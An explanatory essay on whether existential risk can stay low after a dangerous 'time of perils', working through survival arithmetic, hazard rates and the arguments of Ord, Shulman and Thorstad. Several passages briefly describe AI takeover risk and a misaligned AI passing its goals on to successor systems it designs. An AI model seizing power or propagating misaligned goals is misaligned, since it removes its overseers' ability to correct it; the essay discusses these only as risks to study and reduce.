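# Can existential risk stay low for good after a dangerous period? Lock-in, lasting institutions and the grounds for doubt

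## What it means for existential risk to stay low, and the arithmetic of small risks over long times

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Some philosophers and economists think this risk is unusually high now, because people have built nuclear weapons and may soon build engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence that they cannot control. They expect the risk to fall to a very low level, and stay there, once humanity has learned to manage these technologies. The dangerous period is usually called the time of perils, and this view is called the time of perils hypothesis.

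A fall in risk would not by itself make that claim true. Suppose that by the year 2200 nuclear arsenals are tiny, vaccines arrive within days of a new disease, and AI systems reliably do what people want. The people of 2200 would still have to keep things that way through wars, revolutions and new inventions, and so would the people of 12,200. Whether anyone could do this depends mostly on politics and technology, but we can use arithmetic to work out how low they would have to keep the risk.

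### The main terms

Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but people could also survive one. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described an unrecoverable collapse, in which a disaster ruins both civilisation and the environment and the survivors remain foragers for good. He also described an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole globe and nobody can ever get free of it. Both count as existential catastrophes only because they are permanent. A dark age from which people recovered after a thousand years would be a horror, but not an existential catastrophe.

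Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, divided such risks into four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In one of them, "subsequent ruination", humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning it has essentially every important technology, and its prospects are good, but something later ruins them. Bostrom thought this unlikely, and perhaps extremely unlikely after a good start, and people who doubt that risk will stay low are questioning that judgment.

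Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it has two parts, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Ord calls them preserving humanity's potential (getting through the immediate dangers) and protecting it (putting lasting safeguards in place). A society could succeed at the first without ever achieving the second.

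Measuring whether existential risk stays low requires a hazard rate, which is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. A state risk adds to the hazard rate for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. A transition risk arises once, when the world passes from one condition to another. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids and AI as examples. The cumulative chance of a strike by an asteroid of a given size grows every year until somebody can deflect asteroids. The risk from building a superhuman AI begins only with the attempt, and its size does not generally depend on how long the attempt takes.

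Confusing state risks with transition risks can badly distort a forecast. The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticises models that treat superintelligent AI as though humanity had to survive it afresh every year, although it grants that some danger might persist after a successful transition. The opposite error is to treat transition risk as temporary when dangerous transitions keep coming. A civilisation that invents one new technology every century, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, has the same chance of survival as one facing a permanent state risk of 1% per century.

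### How long is "indefinitely"?

People who ask whether risk can stay low indefinitely may mean very different lengths of time. They may mean several centuries, or a thousand years at most. They may mean as long as the Earth remains habitable, which Bostrom, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, puts at about another billion years, or ten million centuries. Or they may mean forever.

Even the last, "for ever", is best read as "for as long as physics allows". In their short mathematical paper *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) note that matter able to store information may be unstable in the very long run. Bostrom does not count such an ending as a catastrophe, provided humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential.

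How low the risk must be depends greatly on the time horizon. A steady risk of 1% per century is low enough for a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, but a 90% chance of lasting a billion years requires a steady risk of about 1 in 95 million per century. The philosopher David Thorstad stresses how demanding such figures are in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which argues that others have overstated the value of reducing existential risk. He notes that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of less than two in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million; the formula yields about 1.8.) With any steady risk above zero, however small, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

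### The survival formula

To survive ten centuries, humanity has to survive the first, then the second, and so on, so its chance of doing so is the product of ten separate chances. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r) multiplied by itself N times. For small r, multiplying by (1 − r) is almost the same as multiplying by e^(−r), and multiplying exponentials amounts to adding their exponents. With time cut into ever finer slices, the approximation becomes exact:

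S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Here S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t, and H(t) is the hazard rate added up from now until t. The hazard rate added up over all future time is the cumulative risk. The most important consequence, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) draw in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and catastrophe, is that surviving forever is possible if and only if cumulative risk is finite. Thorstad uses "cumulative risk" differently, for the probability that a catastrophe happens at least once. The two quantities are nearly equal when small but diverge as they grow, because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a sum of hazards can grow without limit.

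A constant hazard, however small, adds up to an infinite sum over unlimited time. At 0.1% per century, the hazards of ten thousand centuries add up to 10, and the chance of surviving that million years is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. Cutting the risk tenfold, to 0.01% per century, raises the chance to about 37%, but at either rate the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Even if the risk per century keeps falling towards zero, it may not fall fast enough to leave any chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and in general 10% divided by n in century n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms together exceed a half, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. The chance of having survived therefore falls towards zero, but very slowly, since the total time elapsed must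 grow about a thousandfold for the chance to halve.

If instead the risk in century n is 10% divided by n squared, the sum converges and humanity has about an 84% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Sandberg and Armstrong state the general rule. When risk declines as 1/t raised to some power, the total is finite if the power is greater than 1 and infinite if it is 1 or less. (They go on to ask how far spare copies could rescue the infinite cases.)

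| Risk in each century | Survival after 1,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 90% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 99% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01%, constant | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% divided by n | 74% | 37% | 19% | 0 |
| 10% divided by n squared | 85% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

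In the third and fourth rows, a world with a constant 0.01% risk looks far safer for the first thousand years than one whose risk starts at 10% and falls slowly. After a million years their chances of survival are level, and after a billion only the world with falling risk has any real chance of having survived. Low risk today is therefore weak evidence of existential security. The trend matters more, and increasingly so over longer periods.

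The last row is Ord's example from *The Precipice*, the 2020 book that made existential security a standard term. Ord compares risk to a budget that all generations share and cannot renew. Holding risk at 1% per century would exhaust that budget, since civilisation would last only about a hundred centuries on average, roughly 5% of the time humans have survived so far. If risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is better than 90%.

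Two patterns therefore satisfy Ord's definition. In the first, the risk per century trends downward forever, though it may sometimes rise. In the second, it settles at an extremely low and roughly stable level. The second pattern fails over infinite time but works if the future has an end. If the last stars will die in a trillion years, for example, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over the whole period.

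Ord thinks the risk could keep falling without each generation having to work harder than the one before, because some achievements lower the risk in many centuries at once. Examples would be a lasting institution for managing dangerous technology and a better understanding of the dangers. New dangers might also stop appearing. Both suggestions are empirical claims, which the arithmetic can't confirm or refute.

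Halting technological progress would not obviously help either. In the simplest model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and is always above zero. If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays constant, so catastrophe is certain eventually. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object on similar grounds to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, because some risky technology may already exist.

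How strongly this argues against caution depends on what "technology" includes. In the simple model it includes vaccines and disease detection as well as weapons, so stagnation also stops safeguards from improving. The model therefore doesn't describe a society that halts weapons research but keeps working on safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case like this, in which safeguards improve independently of technology while technology raises the hazard. In that case, speeding up technology can make the cumulative risk infinite rather than finite, which reduces the chance of survival to zero.

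### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate or how it will change, and estimates of long-term survival have to account for that uncertainty. Suppose the rate is constant and the evidence leaves even odds between 1% and 0.001% per century. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is then about 50%, because survival is almost impossible at the higher rate and about 99% likely at the lower one. Calculating from the average rate, about 0.5%, would wrongly put the chance under 1%.

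The right method is to calculate the chance of survival under each rate and then average the results. The chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 0.004% at a rate of 1% per century and about 99% at 0.001%. With equal weights, the average is about 50%. Averaging the rates first gives a different answer because survival does not fall in a straight line as the rate rises. Once a rate is high enough to make catastrophe nearly certain, raising it further barely reduces the chance of survival, and the low rate's contribution to the average stays the same.

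The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies the same reasoning to the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% per year, the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. Somebody who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at around 18%. A constant rate of about 0.017% per year would give the same chance, and that is much closer to the lower rate than to the higher one.

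Long survival is also evidence that the risk per century is low. Suppose 1,000 civilisations face a 1% risk per century and another 1,000 face a 0.001% risk. After 100 centuries, about 366 of the first group and 999 of the second remain, so a randomly chosen survivor has a 27% chance of belonging to the more dangerous group, down from 50% at the start. After 1,000 centuries, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. Observers who don't know which group their civilisation belongs to should therefore grow steadily more confident that it is in the safer one as it survives.

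Yet no civilisation in the example has become any safer. The dangerous ones that remain still face a 1% risk in the next century, as they did at the start. As Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted long often go on to last longer, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." A long run of safe centuries would be good news, but it would not itself reduce the risk. Ord also shows that a thing can grow more fragile over time while a rational observer's estimate of its remaining life keeps lengthening. This happens when the true hazard rises as a power of time and the observer is very unsure of its scale, but not when the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age.

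Ord considers a constant but unknown rate that could be anything from zero up to some maximum, with every value equally likely. After a long time t, the effective hazard, meaning the one a rational observer should use, approaches 1/t. An observer who has survived for t should expect about an even chance of surviving for another t. Over the very long run, this is far more hopeful than any known, fixed rate. But a hazard that declines as 1/t falls just too slowly for its total over all time to be finite, so the probability of surviving for ever is still zero.

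Ord also shows that the benefit depends on allowing for rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the hazard is certainly above some floor, the survival curve eventually returns to an ordinary exponential decline. In the two-rate example, the floor is 0.001% per century, which has little effect over 1,000 centuries. Over a billion years, the hazards add up to 100, so even the safe civilisations are gone.

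Being unsure how large a constant risk is therefore cannot produce existential security in the strict sense. A person can rationally give some probability to surviving for ever only if they give some probability to a future in which cumulative risk is finite. That probability need not be large to matter. Someone who gives a 20% chance to the "10% divided by n squared" path, and the rest to constant risks, should put the chance of permanent survival at about 17%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author called the figure a subjective judgment. A better-grounded estimate would need an account of what would lower the hazard and keep it low.

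### How much of the risk is natural?

Humanity has always faced asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases, and the length of time it has survived them puts a limit on how dangerous they can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed a constant natural extinction rate and asked which rates would make such long survival very unlikely. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 870,000 per year, it would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, so the true rate is probably lower. Applied to only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, the same standard gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. A far stricter standard, which rules out only rates that would give *Homo sapiens* less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, gives 1 in 14,000.

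One objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can study its own past, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction rates had been very high, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so quickly, and would therefore have a short history. When they modelled the development of science as a single chance event, the bias loosened their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however rare the event. The bias becomes severe only if it was almost impossible to develop science early. They doubt that it was, partly because some communities in Africa showed modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before it became widespread elsewhere.

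A natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 per year is about 0.01% per century. This is an upper bound, and the true figure may be much lower. Natural risk still matters over the longest horizons, because the fossil record shows five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. Over the next few thousand years, however, it is too small to make much difference to whether humanity survives. The dispute about lasting safety is therefore mainly about the risks that people create.

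The track record is little help in estimating human-made risks. When applied to the 81 years since the first atomic bombs, the same calculation rules out only catastrophe rates above roughly 3% *per year*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough illustration of how easily human-made risk could exceed the natural limits. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most conservative upper limit on natural risk.

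Estimates of total risk rest on judgment and vary considerably. Thorstad cites Ord's estimate of about one in six for this century, and a median estimate of 19% from attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. If the risk is one in six and stays the same every century, humanity has about a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting as long as the Earth stays habitable, the risk per century would have to fall by a factor of more than ten million and stay that low.

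## The view that high risk is a passing phase

People who expect the risk to fall usually point out that humanity acquired the means to destroy itself within the last century and has had little time to learn to control them. If that is why the risk is high, it should fall once people learn to do so.

### Sagan, Parfit and Ord on the dangerous period

The astronomer Carl Sagan described the time of perils in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in a passage that Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, a paper arguing that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. Sagan imagined the same history unfolding on many planets. Life evolves slowly, intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature, and "in a flash, they create world-altering contrivances". Some civilisations set limits on what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils". Others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. (Sagan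 added that the survivors would have to settle space.)

Derek Parfit made a related claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He called the present the hinge of history, and thought that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people act wisely in the next few centuries. A century might be decisive without being dangerous, for example if people then settled on values that lasted forever.

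*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) traces the danger to a widening gap between humanity's power and its wisdom, and calls the situation unsustainable. Ord predicts that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its long-term potential. He is right that a period of such high risk can't last long, because at a risk of one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving two thousand years is under 3%. But this doesn't show whether the period will end in safety or in catastrophe.

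Ord is hopeful because he thinks people cause the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them. His best-known example is the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships were forcing to the surface on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire. But the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, was by luck aboard B-59, and his refusal prevented a nuclear strike.

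The length of the dangerous period matters as much as how it ends. At 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving the period is 64% if it lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten, and about 1 in 70,000 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die anyway. The time of perils hypothesis therefore depends on risk falling to a low level within a few centuries.

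### Ord's plan

Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risks it already faces, then build protections that last, and then think for a long time before making any choice it cannot undo. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he compared the first task to putting out fires and the second to making sure that fire never again becomes a serious threat. The first task is more urgent, but its gains would not last without the second, which Ord thinks will take decades. The second task would begin with people accepting that existential risk is a grave moral matter, then move to international norms, and then to treaties and institutions.

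Governments normally learn from disasters, as they did with aircraft and medicines, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore wants institutions that rely on foresight and never fail. He also hopes humanity itself will change, "becoming the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again".

Ord calls the third stage the Long Reflection. Once reasonably safe, humanity would take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best before creating it, partly because a mistaken choice could itself be an existential catastrophe. If people irreversibly redesigned human nature, or filled the galaxy with one kind of society and could not go back, they might lose most of what the future could have held. The reflection needs much less safety than the future that follows because it would be much shorter. A risk of 1% per century would be low enough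 for a thousand years of reflection, but far too high for the millions of years after that.

Ord offers this as a strategy, which people could fail to follow. To conclude that the time of perils hypothesis is true, we also need reasons to expect that people will follow the strategy, or that risk will fall even if they don't.

### Shulman's seven reasons

The researcher Carl Shulman has given the most concrete grounds for this view. In a 2022 comment, reproduced on the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page, he argued that if civilisation survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. He listed seven brief reasons, and the table adds what each would involve.

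| Shulman's reason | Risk it would lower | Upkeep | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural disease | Stockpiles and defences, mostly idle | Neglect, or misuse of the defences |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop pathogens | Natural and engineered pandemics | Constant, but useful every day | A pathogen that spreads by an unguarded route |
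| Neutral countries can withstand nuclear winter | Extinction or collapse after a nuclear war | Ways to grow food without much sunlight | Attacks on the neutral countries too |
| Local production can regrow after disruption | Unrecoverable collapse | Little, if people use it daily | Loss of energy or knowledge everywhere at once |
| Settlements in space survive local disasters | Disasters confined to one world | Each settlement must support itself | Dangers that can travel |
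| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | AI takeover, and many other dangers | Checks on every new generation of AI | A misaligned system that gains power first |
| AI enforces stable policies, such as arms treaties | Wars with weapons of mass destruction | Enforcement for as long as the policy lasts | Corrupted enforcers |

Protection from natural disasters would do the least to lower existential risk. Ord estimates natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, less than a thousandth of his estimate of total risk for this century. The protection could also do harm. Stockpiled food would help after an asteroid strike, but full safety requires the ability to deflect large asteroids, and Thorstad points out that the same technology could direct one towards the Earth. Mining companies and armies would have uses for it, and Ord opposes developing it for that reason.

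The case is much stronger for pathogens. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes two technologies that fit Shulman's description. The first, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases of known organisms. Laboratories could use it on waste water or airport air to detect an unfamiliar sequence growing exponentially before anyone had symptoms. The second is clean indoor air. Surprisingly little Covid spread on aeroplanes, even between people sitting near each other, and Ord attributes much of this to their ventilation and filters. Offices and schools could install similar systems, or ultraviolet lamps that kill germs with little apparent harm to skin and eyes.

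These defences work against pathogens that nobody has seen before, including engineered ones, and require little of the public. They also prevent colds and flu, so a city would have a reason to maintain them through a century without a pandemic. Research on them helps defenders without helping attackers. But filters would not stop a disease carried by insects or food, and someone designing a weapon could choose one that spreads that way. Ord also expects language models to increase the number of people who can make dangerous pathogens.

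Shulman's point about nuclear winter concerns surviving a nuclear war, not preventing one. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, including in countries that took no part in the war. If those countries could still feed themselves, civilisation would continue there. Any such list can also omit dangers that no one has recognised yet. Ord recalls in the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) that scientists recognised the danger of nuclear winter only around 1983, after 38 years of living with nuclear weapons. A government that set out in 1960 to protect its people from every effect of nuclear war would have missed what may be the worst one.

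Local production would help survivors of a catastrophe recover. A single town with machines that could make most goods, including more such machines, could rebuild an industrial economy without distant suppliers. But machines that make almost anything cheaply could presumably make weapons cheaply too, so the same technology might also make a collapse more likely.

Most of the fall in risk would have to come from making AI safer and defending against pathogens. In 2020 Ord put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from pandemics, against 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. If every other danger disappeared and pandemic risk stayed at 1 in 30 per century, humanity would have only about a 71% chance of lasting a thousand years.

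Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a robustly safe state if it survives the next few centuries. Even a 50% chance of reaching a state that lasts for millions of years gives an expected future of millions of years, so a critic who expects a short future must be almost certain that humanity will never get there. Asked how much risk would remain, Shulman suggested about one in a million per century, roughly his estimate of the chance of encountering an alien civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have a 99% chance of lasting another million years, but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable. The rate would be far lower than today's, but it would have to keep falling for humanity to have a good chance of surviving that long.

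### Whether growing wisdom would bring safety

Sagan expected safety to come from wisdom more than from any device. If humans "accumulate only power and not wisdom", he wrote, "we will surely destroy ourselves". Bostrom similarly wrote in *Superintelligence* that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over this century, as prejudice recedes, knowledge accumulates and people get used to thinking about global risks and distant probabilities.

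In Ord's version, humanity as a whole is like a person in early childhood. As it matures, it could acquire what he calls civilisational virtues, including prudence, patience, compassion and unity. Humanity could become more patient without the average person changing much, because a group can have qualities that its members lack. A university, for example, can plan for the next century even if hardly anyone who works there plans that far ahead in their own life.

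Thorstad replies that none of this provides a mechanism for lowering risk. Sagan and Ord say little about what wisdom is, why it should increase greatly, or how that would lower risk. The trends Bostrom mentions are real possibilities, but they are moderate and familiar, and the hypothesis requires a many-fold drop in risk. Thorstad also notes that Bostrom attributes the hope to an optimist, and that even this optimist doesn't expect saner thinking alone to end the danger.

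Thorstad then examines two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience. Unity would lead governments to value the safety of all people, not just their own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's population already has a twentieth of humanity's interest in survival, so uniting it with the rest would make safety at most twenty times as important to it. (Only China and India are at least this large, not many countries as Thorstad says. For them the factor is about six, and for the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, it is about 24.) To become more patient, governments could create citizens' assemblies or commissioners to speak for future generations, as some have. Thorstad doubts such reforms could persuade largely impatient people to make great sacrifices for the far future, and suspects voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

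The argument about unity is weaker than it looks, because it covers only how much more a united world would care about safety. Rival states also create danger by arming against each other, and they can reduce that danger without caring any more about humanity. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cut their bomber fleets. They sawed aircraft in half and left the pieces on runways, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Each government wanted the other to disarm, and the sawn-up bombers showed that it was doing so. Such agreements can lapse, though. The last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026 with no possibility of renewal, and in 2024 Ord thought arsenals would probably grow again.

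Ord also has a partial answer to the objection about mechanisms. In the same interview he argues that people underrate changes in moral norms. A century ago, many intellectuals assumed that once scientists could engineer genetically superior humans, they would. Scientists have since gained much of that ability, and by Ord's account they hold back mainly because they think it is wrong, even without inspectors in every laboratory. This is evidence that restraint can spread widely even when a technology is tempting. But a single laboratory might be enough to release a pathogen capable of killing most of humanity, whereas a norm against cloning still prevents most cloning if one laboratory in a thousand breaks it.

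Thorstad's reply is much weaker against Shulman's technological reasons. Clean air protects people whether or not they are wise, and they don't have to sacrifice anything for the distant future because they also get fewer colds now. The objection about impatience applies mainly to safeguards that do nothing until disaster strikes, such as food production for a nuclear winter. It also applies to some extent to pandemic defences, because somebody has to pay to install them. According to Ord, British and American spending on biodefence after Covid was disappointing from the start. Many people in biosecurity had expected governments to be overcautious for a while before losing interest. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. His objections to the appeal to wisdom therefore don't answer the AI reasons on which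 Shulman's case most depends.

### How Ord's assessment has changed since 2020

If the world were already leaving the dangerous period, we might expect Ord's risk estimates to have fallen. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that since 2020 climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while some changes had raised pandemic and AI risk and others had lowered them. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much.

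Only part of the fall in climate risk came from human action. The world has moved away from the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, partly because governments and companies acted. But the United Nations' climate panel also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming without making the climate itself any safer. Nuclear risk rose for more concrete reasons. Russia invaded Ukraine, a new arms race became likely, and the MacArthur Foundation withdrew its funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, which had been about 45% of the field's total.

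In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), Ord thought the case for AI risk had become less speculative since he wrote his book. He thought AI was the greatest danger of this decade, but would not guess what the greatest danger might be in seventy years.

In the July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord concentrated on AI systems that help to build their successors. He thought a runaway intelligence explosion was unlikely but credible, and saw four dangers even in a milder acceleration. AI could become more capable faster than people learn to control it. A misaligned system could pass its goals on to the systems it designs. Society could miss the smaller accidents that normally prompt regulation. The first company to speed up could gain an overwhelming lead. Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence that lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He accepts that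 this could backfire if many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race, but he also thinks the moratorium could become easier to maintain as people grew used to it.

Ord's median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. This implies roughly a one-in-ten chance, or more, that such AI is over a century away. In that case, people would live with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens for at least another century before they could have the AI protection that Shulman describes.

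## The view that risk will not fall far enough or stay down

Existential risk could fall far below its present level and still be too high for humanity to last. It could also become very low and later rise again. Thorstad has developed both doubts in detail, starting from the question of how much good it does to reduce the risk if it is as high as Ord believes. The answer depends almost entirely on what happens to the risk afterwards.

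### The value of safety when risk stays constant

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad begins with a simple model that Ord devised. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. After extinction there is no further value. People who survive this century gain v and then face the same prospects as before, so the expected value of the future, V, equals (1 − r)(v + V). Solving for V gives:

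V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Survivors gain this century and everything after it, which is worth v + V, or v/r. The policy is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even removing it entirely is worth only one century. A higher risk gives the policy more to remove, but it also shortens the expected future that the policy protects, and the two effects cancel exactly.

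Thorstad tries several changes that might make the value much larger. One assumes that life improves, so that the nth century is worth n² times as much as the first. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 5 million v if the risk is 0.02% per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20%. Another assumes that the policy works forever. At 20% risk, a policy that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth five-ninths of v, and a 90% cut would be worth 45v. The 90% cut would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would leave a risk of 2% per century, and humanity could then expect to last only about 5,000 years.

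### A short peril followed by low risk

Thorstad gets much larger values only by adding a time of perils. The risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain within the perilous period, which never exceeds fv. The second part is the gain from reaching safety, which is the chance that the policy prevents a catastrophe this century, times the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The following are Thorstad's results for a 10% cut when risk is 20% per century during the perilous period.

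| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(In the text of the draft, Thorstad gives 160v for a two-century peril followed by a 0.1% risk. The table and the formula both give 16v.)

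If the peril lasts two centuries, cutting the later risk tenfold makes the policy about ten times as valuable, because the safe future lasts ten times as long. But the later risk hardly matters if the peril lasts fifty centuries, because humanity will almost certainly not survive that long. Anyone who thinks that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value must therefore argue both that the peril will be short and that the later risk will be very low. Evidence for one claim need not support the other. A treaty that abolished nuclear weapons in 2100 might help to end the peril soon, but it would not show that the risk would stay at 0.01% for the next million years.

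The model shows how much depends on the two claims, but not that either is false. Thorstad argues against them by responding to people who hope that wisdom, economic growth or space settlement will lower the risk. His paper expressly leaves AI aside, so Shulman could accept every number in the table. A low value for the policy also doesn't mean that humanity is about to die out. If humanity survived the dangerous period and then faced a risk of 1% per century, it could expect to last another ten thousand years, about twice as long as recorded history.

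A reader of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an EA Forum version of the argument, objected that it depends mostly on the assumption of constant later risk. Even at 0.01% per century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The reader found this absurd, since engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times less likely to fail, and a larger and richer population should be harder to destroy. But the reader made an exception for a world in which any one person could destroy everyone, since a larger population would contain more people who might try.

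Thorstad replied that, in most models, humanity has a chance of never dying out only if the risk keeps falling indefinitely, at an exponential rate or faster. The arithmetic requires less than that, because a risk that falls as 1/n², where n is the number of periods elapsed, also leaves a good chance of permanent survival. But the risk must still keep falling for as long as humanity exists. The comparison with engineering does little to show that it would, because aircraft became safe partly through the study of crashes, and nobody would be left to study an extinction.

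### Risk that falls and then flares up

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, says the strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis claim that existential risk is now perhaps 10–20% per century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low, "with no exceptions", for perhaps a million or a billion years. The last claim could fail even if all the others were true. For example, governments might dismantle their most dangerous weapons, then rebuild them during a war after three thousand safe years.

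Rare relapses into high risk can matter far more than the risk in normal times. Suppose the risk settles at 0.01% per century, but each quiet century brings a 1% chance of a relapse into five centuries at 20% risk each. The chance of surviving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a relapse is fatal about 67% of the time. Relapses therefore add about 0.67 percentage points to the risk per century, 67 times the quiet risk. Expected survival drops from about 10,000 centuries to roughly 150, and the 160v in Thorstad's table drops to about 2.4v.

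In this world, the chance of survival would be over 90% for the first thousand years, about half for ten thousand years and practically zero for a million years. About 97% of centuries would be quiet, so people living in it might easily think they had achieved existential security.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how often relapses would happen or how long they would last. The next table varies both, while keeping the risk at 0.01% per century in quiet periods and 20% during a relapse.

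| Chance of a relapse per quiet century | Length of each relapse | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10,000 centuries |
| 1% | 500 years | about 150 centuries |
| 1% | 100 years | about 480 centuries |
| 1% | 5 years | about 4,700 centuries |
| 0.1% | 500 years | about 1,300 centuries |
| 0.01% | 500 years | about 6,000 centuries |

In the second row, removing the quiet risk would add only about two centuries to expected survival, while ending each relapse within five years would add about 4,500. Thorstad's phrase "with no exceptions" is therefore stricter than necessary, because a society that occasionally relapsed but recovered quickly could still last a very long time. Relapses could also become rarer. If the chance of one in the nth quiet century were 1% divided by n squared, the chance that a relapse ever caused extinction would be only about 1.1%.

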